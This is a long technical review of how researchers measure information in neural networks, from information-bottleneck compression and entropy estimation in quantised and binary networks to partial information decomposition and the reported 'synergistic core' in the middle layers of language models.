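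Geometric compression does no better than information loss as a general explanation of generalisation. Geiger cites the orthonormal network of Goldfeld and colleagues as evidence that good performance doesn't require geometric compression. He thinks clustering by class is plausibly sufficient for good classification, but says this is unproven. Wide and convolutional layers often keep every image in the dataset distinct throughout training, and their networks still classify well. Geiger concludes that a good representation does not have to be a minimal sufficient statistic, the idea that brought the bottleneck into deep learning. He still considers the information plane useful for following the geometry of a layer, provided readers know how it was made.

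### Recovering a layer's input

One way to avoid estimating mutual information is to measure how well a decoder can reconstruct a layer's input. The result of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that a decoder could, in principle, recover a language model's prompt perfectly. But they leave efficient recovery from the final activation alone to future work, so information can be present without being easy to extract.

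*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) measures how well each layer's input can be recovered in practice in nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. For each layer, the researchers collected 40,000 of the small input patches that its filters read and the activations it produced from them. They fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct the patches from the activations, then tested it on 8,000 new patches. Recoverability is the share of the variation in the new patches that the decoder reproduces (R²), so 1 means perfect reconstruction.

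In seven of the nine networks, recoverability in layers with filters larger than a single position fell from about 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last. The fall depended more on the shape of the data than on depth itself. The most consistent factor was the number of independent directions in which the patches varied, compared with the number of output channels available to record them. Four layers of ResNet50 have identical dimensions but recoverabilities of 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. In the second, the patches varied in only about half as many directions as in the others.

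Training had a smaller and less regular effect. Spiridonov and colleagues compared each trained layer with a layer of random weights that received the same patches. The 13 networks included four trained on CIFAR images. In 10 of the 13, the trained layers were on average less recoverable than the random ones. The average difference ranged from −0.103 to +0.039, and no trend held across all the networks. If training generally made layers discard much of their input, the drop would probably be larger and more consistent. The study examined only finished networks, so it can't show whether recoverability rose or fell during training.

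Like adaptive bins, a linear decoder gives the same score whatever the scale of the activations. But the score depends on what the decoder can do. In the noiseless four-input neuron, the best straight-line decoder reproduces 84% of the variation in the inputs at w = 0.5, 67% at w = 1 and 60% at w = 3. A decoder with a lookup table would reproduce all of it in all three cases. Spiridonov and colleagues found that larger decoders kept improving the reconstruction in layers that were real bottlenecks, so they treat their figures as lower bounds.

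They also compared recoverability with exact mutual information, using Gaussian data modelled on the patches of four ResNet18 layers and adding noise to the filters' output. In three of the layers, the trained filters carried less information than random ones at every noise level, for example 206 bits against 261. Yet in two of those three, the trained filters allowed better reconstruction at low noise. Reconstruction error mostly reflects the directions in which the patches vary most, whereas mutual information also counts directions in which they hardly vary. In six of 16 comparisons of trained and random filters, the two measures differed on which filters preserved more.

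## Networks with discrete activations, where mutual information is finite

Like adding noise, restricting each unit to a finite set of output values makes I(X;T) finite. The network is still deterministic, so I(X;T) equals the layer's entropy, which is at most d log₂ m bits for d units with m possible values each. The same limit applies to binned activations.

With discrete activations, two inputs can produce exactly the same pattern, which almost never happens with continuous tanh units. In the earlier example of the four-sided die, a layer of two units that output 0 or 1 might map the four faces to 00, 01, 10 and 11 early in training, so I(X;T) is 2 bits. If the weights change so that both odd faces give 00 and both even faces give 11, I(X;T) drops to 1 bit.

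The calculation is the same as for binned activations, but the next layer also receives the rounded values, so any fall in mutual information is a real loss of information and the data processing inequality holds.

### Rounding to 4, 8 and 32 bits

Lorenzen and colleagues used quantisation-aware training, which engineers developed to make networks small enough for phones. For each layer, the program records the smallest and largest activation during an epoch and places 2ᵏ evenly spaced values between them. It rounds every activation to one of these values before passing it on, but computes the gradients as if there were no rounding.

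They trained tanh and ReLU networks on the 2017 task for 8,000 epochs, with 50 runs of each, mostly at k = 8 bits (256 values per unit). They ran all 4,096 possible inputs through the network and counted how many produced each state. The inputs are equally likely, so the counts give the exact probabilities.

| Layer | Tanh, 8 bits | ReLU, 8 bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output | Fitting, then compression | Fitting, then compression |
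| Last hidden layer | Fitting, interrupted by a small compression, then a longer compression | Fitting, then a slight further rise in I(X;T) after about 1,800 epochs |
| Earlier hidden layers | Almost constant at a high level | Fitting, with little or no compression |

These results partly support both sides of the dispute. Compression in the last tanh layer is not an artefact of binning, which favours Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby. But only one hidden layer compressed, whereas the 2017 paper had reported compression in all of them, and the ReLU network behaved much as Saxe and colleagues had found. The abstract reports a fitting phase in every layer, which somewhat overstates the fitting in the earlier tanh layers, because they had nearly all the label information from the start.

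At 32-bit precision, the layers lost almost no information. At 4 bits, or 16 values per unit, more of the tanh layers separated on the information plane, and the plot resembled the one from 2017. That makes sense, because the 30 bins used in 2017 amount to just under 5 bits per unit.

The 4-bit networks were also slightly less accurate. Lorenzen and colleagues conclude that the binning in earlier studies had discarded information the networks needed. This is plausible, but lost information may not explain the whole drop in accuracy. Coarse rounding also makes a network harder to train, because the gradients are computed as if there were no rounding.

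ReLU layers can compress in this setting too. On MNIST, an 8-bit ReLU network with hidden layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 units showed small compression phases around epoch 1,500, but the two-unit layer limited its accuracy to about 90%. A network with four layers of ten units and a small convolutional network both reached about 95% or more, and the mutual information in their hidden layers stayed near its maximum throughout training. Ten 8-bit units have 2⁸⁰ possible states and MNIST has only 70,000 images, so two images rarely need to share a state.

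In a supplementary experiment that deserves more attention, the researchers first trained networks on the 2017 task with shuffled labels for 1,000 epochs. The hidden layers that could still gain information about the inputs did so. They also gained information about the *true* labels, although accuracy on those labels did not improve.

I(T;Y) is high whenever the layer's state determines the label, which is always the case if every input has its own state. Similarly, a unique serial number printed on each photograph would carry full information about what is in it. Part of a hidden layer's "fitting phase" can therefore come from inputs becoming distinguishable, even if the layer hasn't organised them in any useful way.

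### How many samples a binary layer needs

Raj, Nayak and Kalyani (2020), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics of Binary Neural Networks via Information Bottleneck*, had already studied the extreme case of rounding, networks whose weights and activations were all either −1 or +1. They saw no explicit compression phase on the 2017 task. On MNIST, the layers compressed from the beginning, with no separate fitting phase first. This compression occurred even though the variation of the gradients shrank along with their average, which is not what the diffusion argument requires.

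The last three hidden layers of that MNIST network had 20 units each. Twenty binary units have about a million possible states, but the training set has only 60,000 images. Nothnagel and Geiger argue that this is too few to reliably estimate the entropy of such a layer.

The usual method is the plug-in estimator, which treats observed frequencies as if they were the true probabilities. To see where it fails, Nothnagel and Geiger generated 1,000 random binary vectors at a time, with between 1 and 20 dimensions. Each dimension was an independent coin flip, so they knew the true entropy. The estimates began to fall short at about seven dimensions. For fair coins, one can calculate what the estimator should give on average:

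| Dimensions | Possible states | True entropy (bits) | Average estimate from 1,000 samples (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 32 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 128 | 7 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 9.2 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 15 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20 | 10.0 |

With 20 dimensions, nearly every sample is the only one in its state, so the estimator treats the data as 1,000 equally likely states and returns log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits. It would return the same number for 200 dimensions, because the estimate saturates at log₂ N for N samples.

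For a safe limit, Nothnagel and Geiger turned to Wu and Yang (2014), in *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation*. The rule they took from it is that the number of samples should be at least about

k² / (log k)²

where k is the number of possible states. With base-2 logarithms, this gives 334 samples for seven binary units, 1,024 for eight and 10,486 for ten. The validation set of the 2017 task has about 800 patterns and the MNIST test set has 10,000 images, so the limits are about seven and ten units.

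These limits are only approximate, because Wu and Yang's theorem leaves out a constant factor. With natural logarithms, which they use, ten units would need about 21,800 samples. The theorem also describes when the plug-in estimator does about as well as the best possible estimator in the worst case, not when its error becomes small. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (Jiao, Venkat and colleagues, 2014) showed that the error is small if the samples greatly outnumber the states.

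When samples are plentiful, the plug-in estimate is too low by about (k − 1)/2N nats. For ten units and 10,000 images that is 0.07 bits, and for seven units and 800 patterns it is 0.11 bits. Neither error would change an information plane much.

Saturation also hides compression more readily than it creates it, because a saturated curve can stay flat while the true value falls. But if the curve drops far below log₂ N, many of the sampled inputs must have started to share states. The compression that Raj and colleagues saw on MNIST is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

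### Compression in 375 binary networks

Nothnagel and Geiger trained 125 configurations three times each, for 3,000 epochs. They used the 2017 task, MNIST, FashionMNIST (small grey images of clothing in ten classes) and CIFAR-10. The fully connected hidden layers had binary activations and ordinary weights. Some networks also had convolutional layers, which they left unrounded. They varied layer width and the strength of weight decay, and measured information mainly in the last hidden layers, on data held out from training.

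They summarised each layer's history with a compression factor:

(highest I(X;T) during training − average I(X;T) over the last 50 epochs) / highest I(X;T) during training

A layer whose mutual information peaks at 8 bits and ends at 6 has a compression factor of 25%. Most experiments reached at least that. Stronger weight decay increased compression fairly clearly on the 2017 task and CIFAR-10, and less clearly on the other two datasets.

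The factor says how far a layer ends below its peak, but not when the fall happened. It is positive for any layer that doesn't finish at its highest value, as Nothnagel and Geiger point out. They nevertheless call the phenomenon "late-stage" compression. The individual information planes they show look rather different from one another:

- On MNIST, the last hidden layer of a network with 96.8% accuracy compressed within the first hundred epochs. It ended slightly above log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, which suggests roughly one pattern per digit.
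- On FashionMNIST (83.0%), the last hidden layer compressed for a while and then gained information until it nearly matched the layer before it. At that point it was probably only relabelling the earlier layer's patterns.
- On CIFAR-10 (53.3%), I(X;T) fell early and faster than label information rose.

The MNIST network most resembles the theory, but its compression took up only about 3% of training. In the 2017 experiments, compression began after fitting and took up nearly all the rest of training. These networks provide good evidence that binary layers lose information during training, but not that they do so in a long second phase.

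### Remaining information and accuracy

For each group of networks, Nothnagel and Geiger calculated the rank correlation between the information left in a layer at the end of training and accuracy on held-out data. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the values. It is +1 if the networks have the same order by information as by accuracy, and −1 if the order is exactly reversed.

A negative value means that networks that kept less information did better, which supports the bottleneck theory, while a positive value means that they did worse.

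| Dataset | Group | Layer | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 task | Varying weight decay | Last hidden | +0.55 |
| MNIST | Network modelled on Raj and colleagues | Last hidden | −0.76 |
| MNIST | LeNet5 (a small convolutional network) | Last hidden | −0.57 |
| MNIST | Hourglass | Last hidden | +0.78 |
| FashionMNIST | Small network | Last hidden | +0.77 |
| FashionMNIST | Bottleneck | Last hidden | +0.86 |
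| CIFAR-10 | LeNet5 | Last hidden | −0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small LeNet5 | Last hidden | −0.26 (not significant) |

Of the 19 correlations in the paper, 12 are significantly positive, 4 are significantly negative and 3 are not significant. Taken at face value, compression was associated with worse performance three times as often as with better performance.

That count overstates the case against compression, though. Four of the positive values, including the highest, come from the "bottleneck" and "hourglass" groups, in which one layer had between 2 and 10 units. Two binary units have only four possible patterns, so a network that passes everything through them can predict at most four of the ten classes. Its accuracy will be low, and every later layer will have at most 2 bits of information. A positive correlation was therefore close to inevitable in these groups. Two more of the positive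 values come from layers of eight and ten units on the 2017 task, above the paper's own limit of seven units. The remaining results are mixed, with six significant positive values and four negative ones.

Underfitting explains part of the pattern. A network underfits when it fails to learn even its training data well. In the die example with parity as the label, a layer that keeps only the parity of the face drops from 2 bits to 1 and loses nothing useful. A layer that then discards the parity too drops to 0 bits and is useless. Both changes count as compression on the horizontal axis, and only the label information distinguishes them.

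Strong weight decay can cause useless compression. In the small network on FashionMNIST, accuracy and remaining information both rose with a little weight decay and fell when it became too strong, which produced the positive correlation. Accuracy often rises and then falls as weight decay increases. If information changes steadily in one direction over the same range, the sign of the correlation depends on which strengths the researchers tested. Nothnagel and Geiger make this point about their CIFAR-10 results.

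This explanation doesn't account for every result. In the MNIST group with the correlation of −0.76, stronger weight decay lowered accuracy but raised the remaining information. The paper calls this surprising and doesn't explain it.

Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) also ran into a similar problem, with larger networks. In *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, they trained about 500 networks, including convolutional networks and a small transformer, with built-in noise that keeps mutual information finite. In one set of experiments, the training objective penalised information about the input that was irrelevant to the label. The rank correlation between remaining information and test accuracy was +0.74. But the networks with the least remaining information had the heaviest penalty and had underfitted, so a positive correlation would be expected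 whether or not milder compression helps.

In the other set, the noise multiplied each activation by a random number close to 1, and the researchers varied a reward or penalty for clustering. The correlation with training accuracy in this set was only −0.17.

The same study complicates the link between clustering and information. Goldfeld and colleagues had found that the two kinds of compression go together as a noisy network trains. Across finished networks, Adilova and colleagues found that tighter clusters usually went with *more* information. This is possible because what matters is the spread of a cluster relative to the noise. If the activations within a class vary along one direction with standard deviation s, and the noise has standard deviation σ, they carry

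½ log₂(1 + s²/σ²)

bits about which member of the class the input was, assuming both are Gaussian. A loose cluster with s = 1 and σ = 1 carries 0.5 bits. A cluster ten times tighter, with s = 0.1 and σ = 0.01, carries 3.3. The relation was not stable either. In three of the settings with multiplicative noise, the correlation between the information and a measure of how loose the clusters were came out at −0.54, 0.27 and 0.37. Adilova and colleagues suspect that how well each network generalises affects both quantities, but they did not test this.

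### Two meanings of "exact"

Nothnagel and Geiger think the results of Lorenzen and colleagues, whose title includes the word "exact", are unreliable. A layer of eight 8-bit units has 2⁶⁴ possible states, about 10¹⁹, so under the rule for binary layers it would need about 10³⁵ samples. Nothnagel and Geiger add that the published estimates were close to log₂ N in the early layers, as would happen if the estimates had saturated.

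The figure of 10³⁵ samples is too high if the aim is only a small error, since having many more samples than states would be enough. But collecting even 10¹⁹ samples is infeasible in practice. The main disagreement is about which inputs the mutual information refers to.

Lorenzen and colleagues treat the dataset as the whole distribution. If X is one of 4,096 equally likely patterns, a layer can occupy at most 4,096 of its possible states. Running every pattern through the network gives the exact probability of each state, so the mutual information can be calculated without estimation. A result of 12 bits means that every pattern produces its own state, not that an estimator has saturated.

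On the 2017 task this is clearly right, because no other inputs exist, and the 10³⁵ objection does not apply. Nothnagel and Geiger could have done the same, but they measured information on the roughly 800 validation patterns, so they had to distrust their values for the layers of eight and ten units. Using all 4,096 patterns would have given them exact values for these layers too.

MNIST is different because its 70,000 images are a sample of all the digits people might write. The calculation by Lorenzen and colleagues is exact for those images, and they state that they do not consider finite-sample error. The objection holds for the wider population. If all 70,000 images have different states, the mutual information is 16.1 bits for the dataset, but for the population it could be anywhere up to 80 bits with ten 8-bit units.

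The dataset value is the right one for finding out whether training merges the images in a given dataset, and it needs no estimator. Arguments that compression improves generalisation usually need the population value. For instance, the bound in Shwartz-Ziv's thesis contains 2 to the power I(X;T), where I(X;T) is taken over the distribution that the examples come from. Whether a network keeps all its training images distinct or merges many of them does not determine how much information it carries about digits in general.

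### What remains open for large networks

Neither approach works well for networks of practical size. Wide layers keep every input in a dataset distinct even at 8 bits, so the exact dataset value stays constant. Estimating the population value takes samples in proportion to the number of states, which doubles with each additional binary unit. By the rule that allows ten units for 10,000 images, 20 units would need about 2.7 billion images. Nothnagel and Geiger expect better estimators to handle slightly wider layers, but not contemporary networks with common datasets.

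One solution is to reduce the number of states, as Conklin and colleagues did when measuring language models. They scale each activation vector to length 1 and compare its direction with 100 random reference directions. They then divide the vector among these directions, giving larger shares to closer ones. Averaging the shares over 10,000 passages of text gives a distribution over the 100 directions, whose entropy is at most 6.6 bits. In the main analysis, the input X is only the current token, and the measured information is how much this entropy falls once the token is known.

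Saturation is much less of a concern with so few categories, but the method again blurs activations that the model uses at nearly full precision. If the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues applies, the true value stays constant during training, so a two-phase curve must come from changes in how the directions are arranged. Conklin and colleagues claim only to measure a quantity that is useful for comparisons on the same data, not the entropy of the model's true distribution. They found that 50 reference directions gave the same shape of curve as 100.

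Across 47 language models, the rank correlation between measured input information and average benchmark performance was −0.38, so models with less input information did somewhat better. The ratio of output information to input information predicted performance better, with a correlation of 0.52. During training, the OLMo2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters expanded and then compressed, while the one with 1 billion oscillated and drifted away from the bound. In the older Pythia family, the smaller model, with 1.4 billion parameters, compressed, while the larger one, with 6.9 billion, was still expanding late in training. Conklin and colleagues think the larger Pythia model had seen too little data.

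Instead of estimating entropy, Spiridonov and colleagues measured how well a linear decoder could recover a layer's input in large image networks. Training had no uniform effect on this recoverability. To find out why, they copied one property at a time from trained filters to random ones. Copying the directions to which the filters respond raised recoverability in 11 of 13 networks. Copying how unevenly the filters weight those directions tended to lower it, as did copying how often each unit is active. Training therefore seems to push recoverability both up and down, and the balance differs between networks.

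## The reported synergistic core in large language models

The bottleneck studies treated all the activations of a layer as a single variable and measured how much information it carried. Partial information decomposition (PID) takes several variables and divides their information about a target into what only one of them provides, what each of them provides, and what they provide only together, which is called synergy. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues applied an extension of PID to pairs of components in language models. They reported that the middle layers contain a "synergistic core" like one in the human brain, and that damaging it harms the models more than damaging other parts does.

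### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are fair coins that each show 0 or 1, and the target Y is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Someone who sees only the first coin can't guess Y better than chance, so I(X₁;Y) = 0. The same is true of the second coin. Someone who sees both knows Y exactly, so I(X₁,X₂;Y) = 1 bit, and all of it is synergy.

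In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) compare synergy to an encrypted letter that arrives with a second letter explaining how to decrypt it. If both letters contained the same plain message, the information would be redundant. Information contained in only one letter would be unique.

Williams and Beer, who introduced PID in 2010, split the information from two sources into redundancy R, unique information U₁ and U₂, and synergy S:

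I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂

The left-hand sides are ordinary mutual informations, but three equations cannot determine four unknowns. They fix only the difference between synergy and redundancy:

S − R = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y)

Calculating the individual values requires an additional rule for one of the four parts, usually redundancy. Any rule that gives a higher value for redundancy on the same data must also give a higher value for synergy, by the same amount. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and report no consensus on which is best.

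The most common choice in the studies below is minimum-mutual-information (MMI) redundancy, which Barrett designed for Gaussian variables:

R = min{ I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y) }

The less informative source then has no unique information, and synergy is the information the two sources provide together beyond what the more informative one provides alone. The table applies the rule to fair coins.

| Target Y | I(X₁;Y) | I(X₂;Y) | I(X₁,X₂;Y) | R | U₁ + U₂ | S |
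| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exclusive-or of two independent coins | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The first of two independent coins | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One coin, with both sources copies of it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both of two independent coins | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When the target consists of both independent coins, some other rules would count only unique information, 2 bits in total. MMI finds redundancy because it compares how much information each source provides about the target, regardless of whether it is the same information.

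### Decomposing the future of two units

PID has a single target, but in a system that changes over time, each unit has its own future. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, extended PID to this case. Their method, ΦID, decomposes the time-delayed mutual information, which is everything that the present states of two units tell about their next states:

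I(X₁(t), X₂(t); X₁(t+1), X₂(t+1))

With two units, information can be redundant, unique to unit 1, unique to unit 2 or synergistic. Information of any kind now can take any of the four forms at the next step, so the total has 16 parts, called atoms. For example, Syn→Un₁ is information available now only from both units together and at the next step only from unit 1.

Ordinary information theory and PID give 15 equations for the 16 atoms, so ΦID needs one more rule. The MMI version sets Red→Red, the information that is redundant now and stays redundant, to the smallest of the four mutual informations between one unit now and one unit at the next step.

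The language-model studies also use Syn→Syn, the information that is synergistic now and stays synergistic. Write I(a→b) for the mutual information between the present of a and the future of b, where a and b can each be unit 1, unit 2 or both (12). Solving the equations under the MMI rule gives

Syn→Syn = I(12→12) − max{I(1→12), I(2→12)} − max{I(12→1), I(12→2)} + max{I(1→1), I(2→1)} + max{I(1→2), I(2→2)} − max{ min{I(1→1), I(1→2)}, min{I(2→1), I(2→2)} }

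Three small systems show how the two atoms behave.

| System | Total information (bits) | Red→Red | Syn→Syn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both units hold the same random bit and keep it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both bits are redrawn at each step, but whether they match stays the same | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Each unit holds its own random bit and keeps it | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Mediano and colleagues use a two-bit system with constant parity as their example of pure Syn→Syn. Neither bit predicts anything alone, but together they predict whether the next two bits will match.

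The 2 bits of synergy for two units that never interact are harder to accept, because one would expect only unique information there. The formula does give 2 bits of unique information, but it also gives 2 bits of Syn→Syn, which are offset by negative atoms elsewhere. Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua and colleagues (2026) note in *DIPHINE* that the MMI version of ΦID can produce negative atoms.

They also proved that, under certain assumptions, Syn→Syn is the hardest of the 16 atoms to estimate. This is probably because Syn→Syn is calculated by adding and subtracting six mutual information terms, each with its own error, whereas Red→Red is a single term.

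Mediano and colleagues classify both atoms as storage, because the information stays where it was. A high Syn→Syn value therefore means that joint information persists from one step to the next. If two units combined their separate information into something new, this would appear under other ΦID atoms, such as Un₁→Syn.

### From attention heads to a ranking

Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads. At each new token, a head looks back over the earlier tokens, takes information from those it weights most heavily, and outputs a vector. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues treated the heads as the units in their ΦID analysis.

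1. They wrote ten prompts in each of six categories: correcting grammar, labelling parts of speech, simple arithmetic, common sense, creative thinking, and emotional and social understanding. One prompt asks how many apples are left if you have 15 and give away 5, and another asks for a description of humans who have evolved to live underwater.
2. The model generated a 100-token response to each prompt. For every token, they reduced the output of each head to its L2 norm, which is the length of the vector.
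3. For every pair of heads, they applied ΦID to the two series of norms. They took Syn→Syn as the pair's synergy and Red→Red as its redundancy.
4. They averaged these values over time and prompts, and then, for each head, over all the pairs that included it.
5. They ranked the heads by synergy and again by redundancy, and subtracted the second rank from the first.

The L2 norm discards the direction of a vector. The vectors (3, 4) and (−5, 0) both have length 5, so a head that switched between them would show no change in norm. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the norm is a simplification and can't capture everything a head encodes.

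The final score is relative because it is a head's synergy rank minus its redundancy rank, both counted from the lowest. In a model with 200 heads, a head ranked 180th for synergy and 30th for redundancy scores 150. The scores in a model always average zero, however much synergy the model contains. A head with a high score ranks much higher for synergy than for redundancy, but it may still have fewer bits of synergy than of redundancy. The paper's claim that synergistic processing dominates the middle layers should therefore be read as a comparison with other layers.

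Looking only at pairs also limits what the method can find. A model with 300 heads has 44,850 pairs, which is a manageable number to analyze, but Riedl and Rosas point out that a full decomposition becomes intractable with six or more sources. If a target were the exclusive-or of three coins, no pair of them would carry any information about it, and a pairwise analysis would miss the synergy.

### Which estimator did the study use?

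The redundancy formula in the methods section is Williams and Beer's original rule. For each value of the target, it takes the smaller of the two sources' information, then averages the results over all values. MMI instead averages each source's information first and then takes the smaller average.

Riedl and Rosas, however, write that the study used MMI, and Rosas is an author of both papers. The study credits an implementation by Mediano and colleagues. A function from the same group, Imperial MIND Lab's *phyid.calculate.calc_PhiID*, uses Gaussian variables and MMI redundancy by default. So the results probably come from a Gaussian estimator with MMI, although the study states no distributional assumption. It used a time lag of one token and mentions no bias correction.

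The Gaussian assumption makes estimation easy because only correlations matter. Two variables with correlation r have

I = −½ log₂(1 − r²)

bits of mutual information, which is 0.21 bits for a correlation of 0.5 and 1.20 bits for 0.9. If the researchers analysed each response separately, they had 99 transitions from one token to the next. With that many independent samples, two unrelated pairs of series would seem to share about 0.03 bits on average, so the missing correction may not matter much unless the real values are small. Successive tokens are not independent samples, though, and that makes the error larger.

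The assumption also means that a Gaussian estimator cannot detect exclusive-or synergy. In the exclusive-or example, neither coin correlates with the target, so the estimator finds no information about the target, even from both coins together. It also finds none in the system where only the parity stays the same. If the study did use this estimator, the synergy it reported must come from linear relations between the sizes of the heads' outputs, not from exclusive-or relations.

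### The middle-layer pattern

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues analysed models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, along with DeepSeek V2 Lite. The DeepSeek model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many specialised subnetworks, called experts. For this model, they used the experts as units instead of the attention heads.

In all these families, the average score was highest in the middle layers and lower at both ends. Each model's curve was rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the curves can be compared in shape but not in strength. The agreement between heads and experts is evidence that the pattern isn't specific to attention.

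They also built two networks from the pairwise values, one with connections weighted by synergy and the other by redundancy. The synergy network had higher global efficiency, meaning short paths link most of its nodes. The redundancy network was more modular, meaning it divided more clearly into groups. Luppi and colleagues had reported the same two properties in the human brain in 2022. They found synergy concentrated in regions that support complex thought, and redundancy in sensory and motor regions.

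Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether the pattern was simply a product of the transformer architecture. They reasoned that because the architecture never changes during training, a pattern it produced should be present at every stage and stay much the same. A pattern that reflects learned integration should emerge or strengthen as the model improves. They used snapshots of Pythia-1B that its developers had released from throughout its training. In the earliest snapshots the scores showed no clear order. The upside-down U appeared gradually and then stabilised.

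This is good evidence that the architecture alone does not produce the pattern, at least in this one model. It is weaker evidence that the pattern reflects integration, because training also changes many other properties of the heads, including how steady their norms are from token to token. Compression in the 2017 tanh networks also appeared only with training, and growing weights were enough to explain it.

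### Removing heads and adding noise

To test whether the synergistic heads matter, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues switched off heads one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They gave the damaged model text that the intact model had written and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the two models' probabilities for each next token. If the intact model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the damaged one gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.53 bits. Because both models are given the same text, an early difference cannot lead to a completely different response.

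Removing attention heads in order of synergy changed the predictions more than removing them in random order, a comparison that used five random runs. This held in all four models tested, including DeepSeek V2 Lite, where experts were removed instead of heads. However, the divergence measures only how much the predictions change, and a changed prediction is not always worse.

A second experiment measured performance directly on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. The researchers added random Gaussian noise to the weights of the 25% most synergistic heads, the most redundant heads or a random selection. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the synergistic heads and least when it was in the redundant ones. The researchers had expected this, since losing one of several copies should do little harm. But the synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, while the random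 ones come from all layers, so the comparison does not show whether synergy or position explains the difference.

The result bears on a disagreement about middle layers. Several studies had found that removing some of them reduced performance only slightly, while others had found especially rich representations in them. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the pruning studies used tasks that need little integration, which made these layers look dispensable.

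### Training half of the heads

If synergistic heads matter most for difficult tasks, training them should help most. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics. In each version, they updated only the most synergistic half of the attention heads, the most redundant half or a random half. They ran each version five times under two kinds of training.

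| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the model learns from | Worked solutions in the OpenMathInstruct-2 dataset | Rewards for its own answers to MATH training problems |
| Synergistic against random half | No significant difference | Better, Hedges' g about 1.4 |
| Synergistic against redundant half | No significant difference | Better, Hedges' g about 5.0 |

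Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the runs, with a correction for small samples. If the accuracy of repeated runs varied by half a percentage point, a value of 5.0 would correspond to a gain of 2.5 points, not a fivefold gain.

With only five runs on each side, the estimates are also imprecise. The approximate 95% intervals are 0 to 2.8 for the comparison with random heads and 2.5 to 7.5 for redundant heads. The synergistic half clearly beat the redundant half, but its advantage over a random half could be very small. Much of the gap between the synergistic and redundant halves may exist because redundant heads are a poor choice to train.

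Each reinforcement learning run lasted 5,000 steps, and the researchers reported its best benchmark score from six checkpoints in the second half. Picking the best of six raises the scores somewhat, but they did this for all three groups.

They explain the difference between the two kinds of training by citing earlier work, which found that supervised fine-tuning tends to produce memorisation while reinforcement learning favours generalisation. They argue that a model can store memorised facts anywhere, so it makes no difference which heads one trains. This explanation is possible, but the two experiments also used different training data, and neither measured memorisation.

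Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that synergistic processing is "a fundamental property of intelligence", because brains and language models developed a similar organisation independently. Neuroscientists could test the prediction they draw from this, that stimulation disrupting the synergistic core of a person's brain should make it harder to transfer a learned rule to a new situation, but not to carry out the task already learned.

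### A second study with the same measure

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, applied the method to five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families. They recorded the norms of the heads while each model answered ten school-level word problems from GSM8K, with up to 2,048 tokens per answer. They state that they used the MMI rule. They also rescaled each series to the same mean and variance, which cannot affect the result because such rescaling leaves mutual information unchanged.

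They name the atoms more cautiously, calling Syn→Syn a "composition score" and Red→Red a "preservation score", and say they do not claim any biological equivalence between language models and brains.

The same concentration appeared in the middle layers of all five models. But in the fully connected blocks alone, which follow attention in each layer, the composition score rose more gradually and peaked later in the network. The exact location of the core therefore depends on which components one measures. In Gemma 3 12B, accuracy on GSM8K fell most after switching off the heads with high composition scores, less after switching off random heads, and least after switching off the heads with high preservation scores, the same order as before.

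Both studies used norms, pairs and the same two atoms, so their agreement shows that the pattern is repeatable but not that it is synergy in any deeper sense. Zhang and colleagues have other evidence about the middle layers that doesn't depend on ΦID. They gave the models sequences that followed the same rule in different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". They then trained a simple classifier on one vocabulary to recognise the rule from a layer's contribution, and tested it on the other. The classifier did best in the middle layers, where the individual words were also harder to identify. This fits the idea that these layers represent abstract relations, whether or not pairs of heads do so synergistically.

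### Other sources and other targets

In both studies, the sources are the norms of two heads' outputs at one token, and the target is the same two norms at the next token. The calculation does not use the correct answer to the prompt. Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task, and the next pair of norms is not obviously such an outcome. Other recent work with PID chose targets closer to what a model is meant to do.

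*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) takes the final answer to a problem as the target. The sources are the current step of a model's written reasoning and all the steps before it. If one step calculates 3x, another calculates 2y and the answer is 3x + 2y, the two steps are mostly synergistic. A step that only repeats an earlier calculation is redundant.

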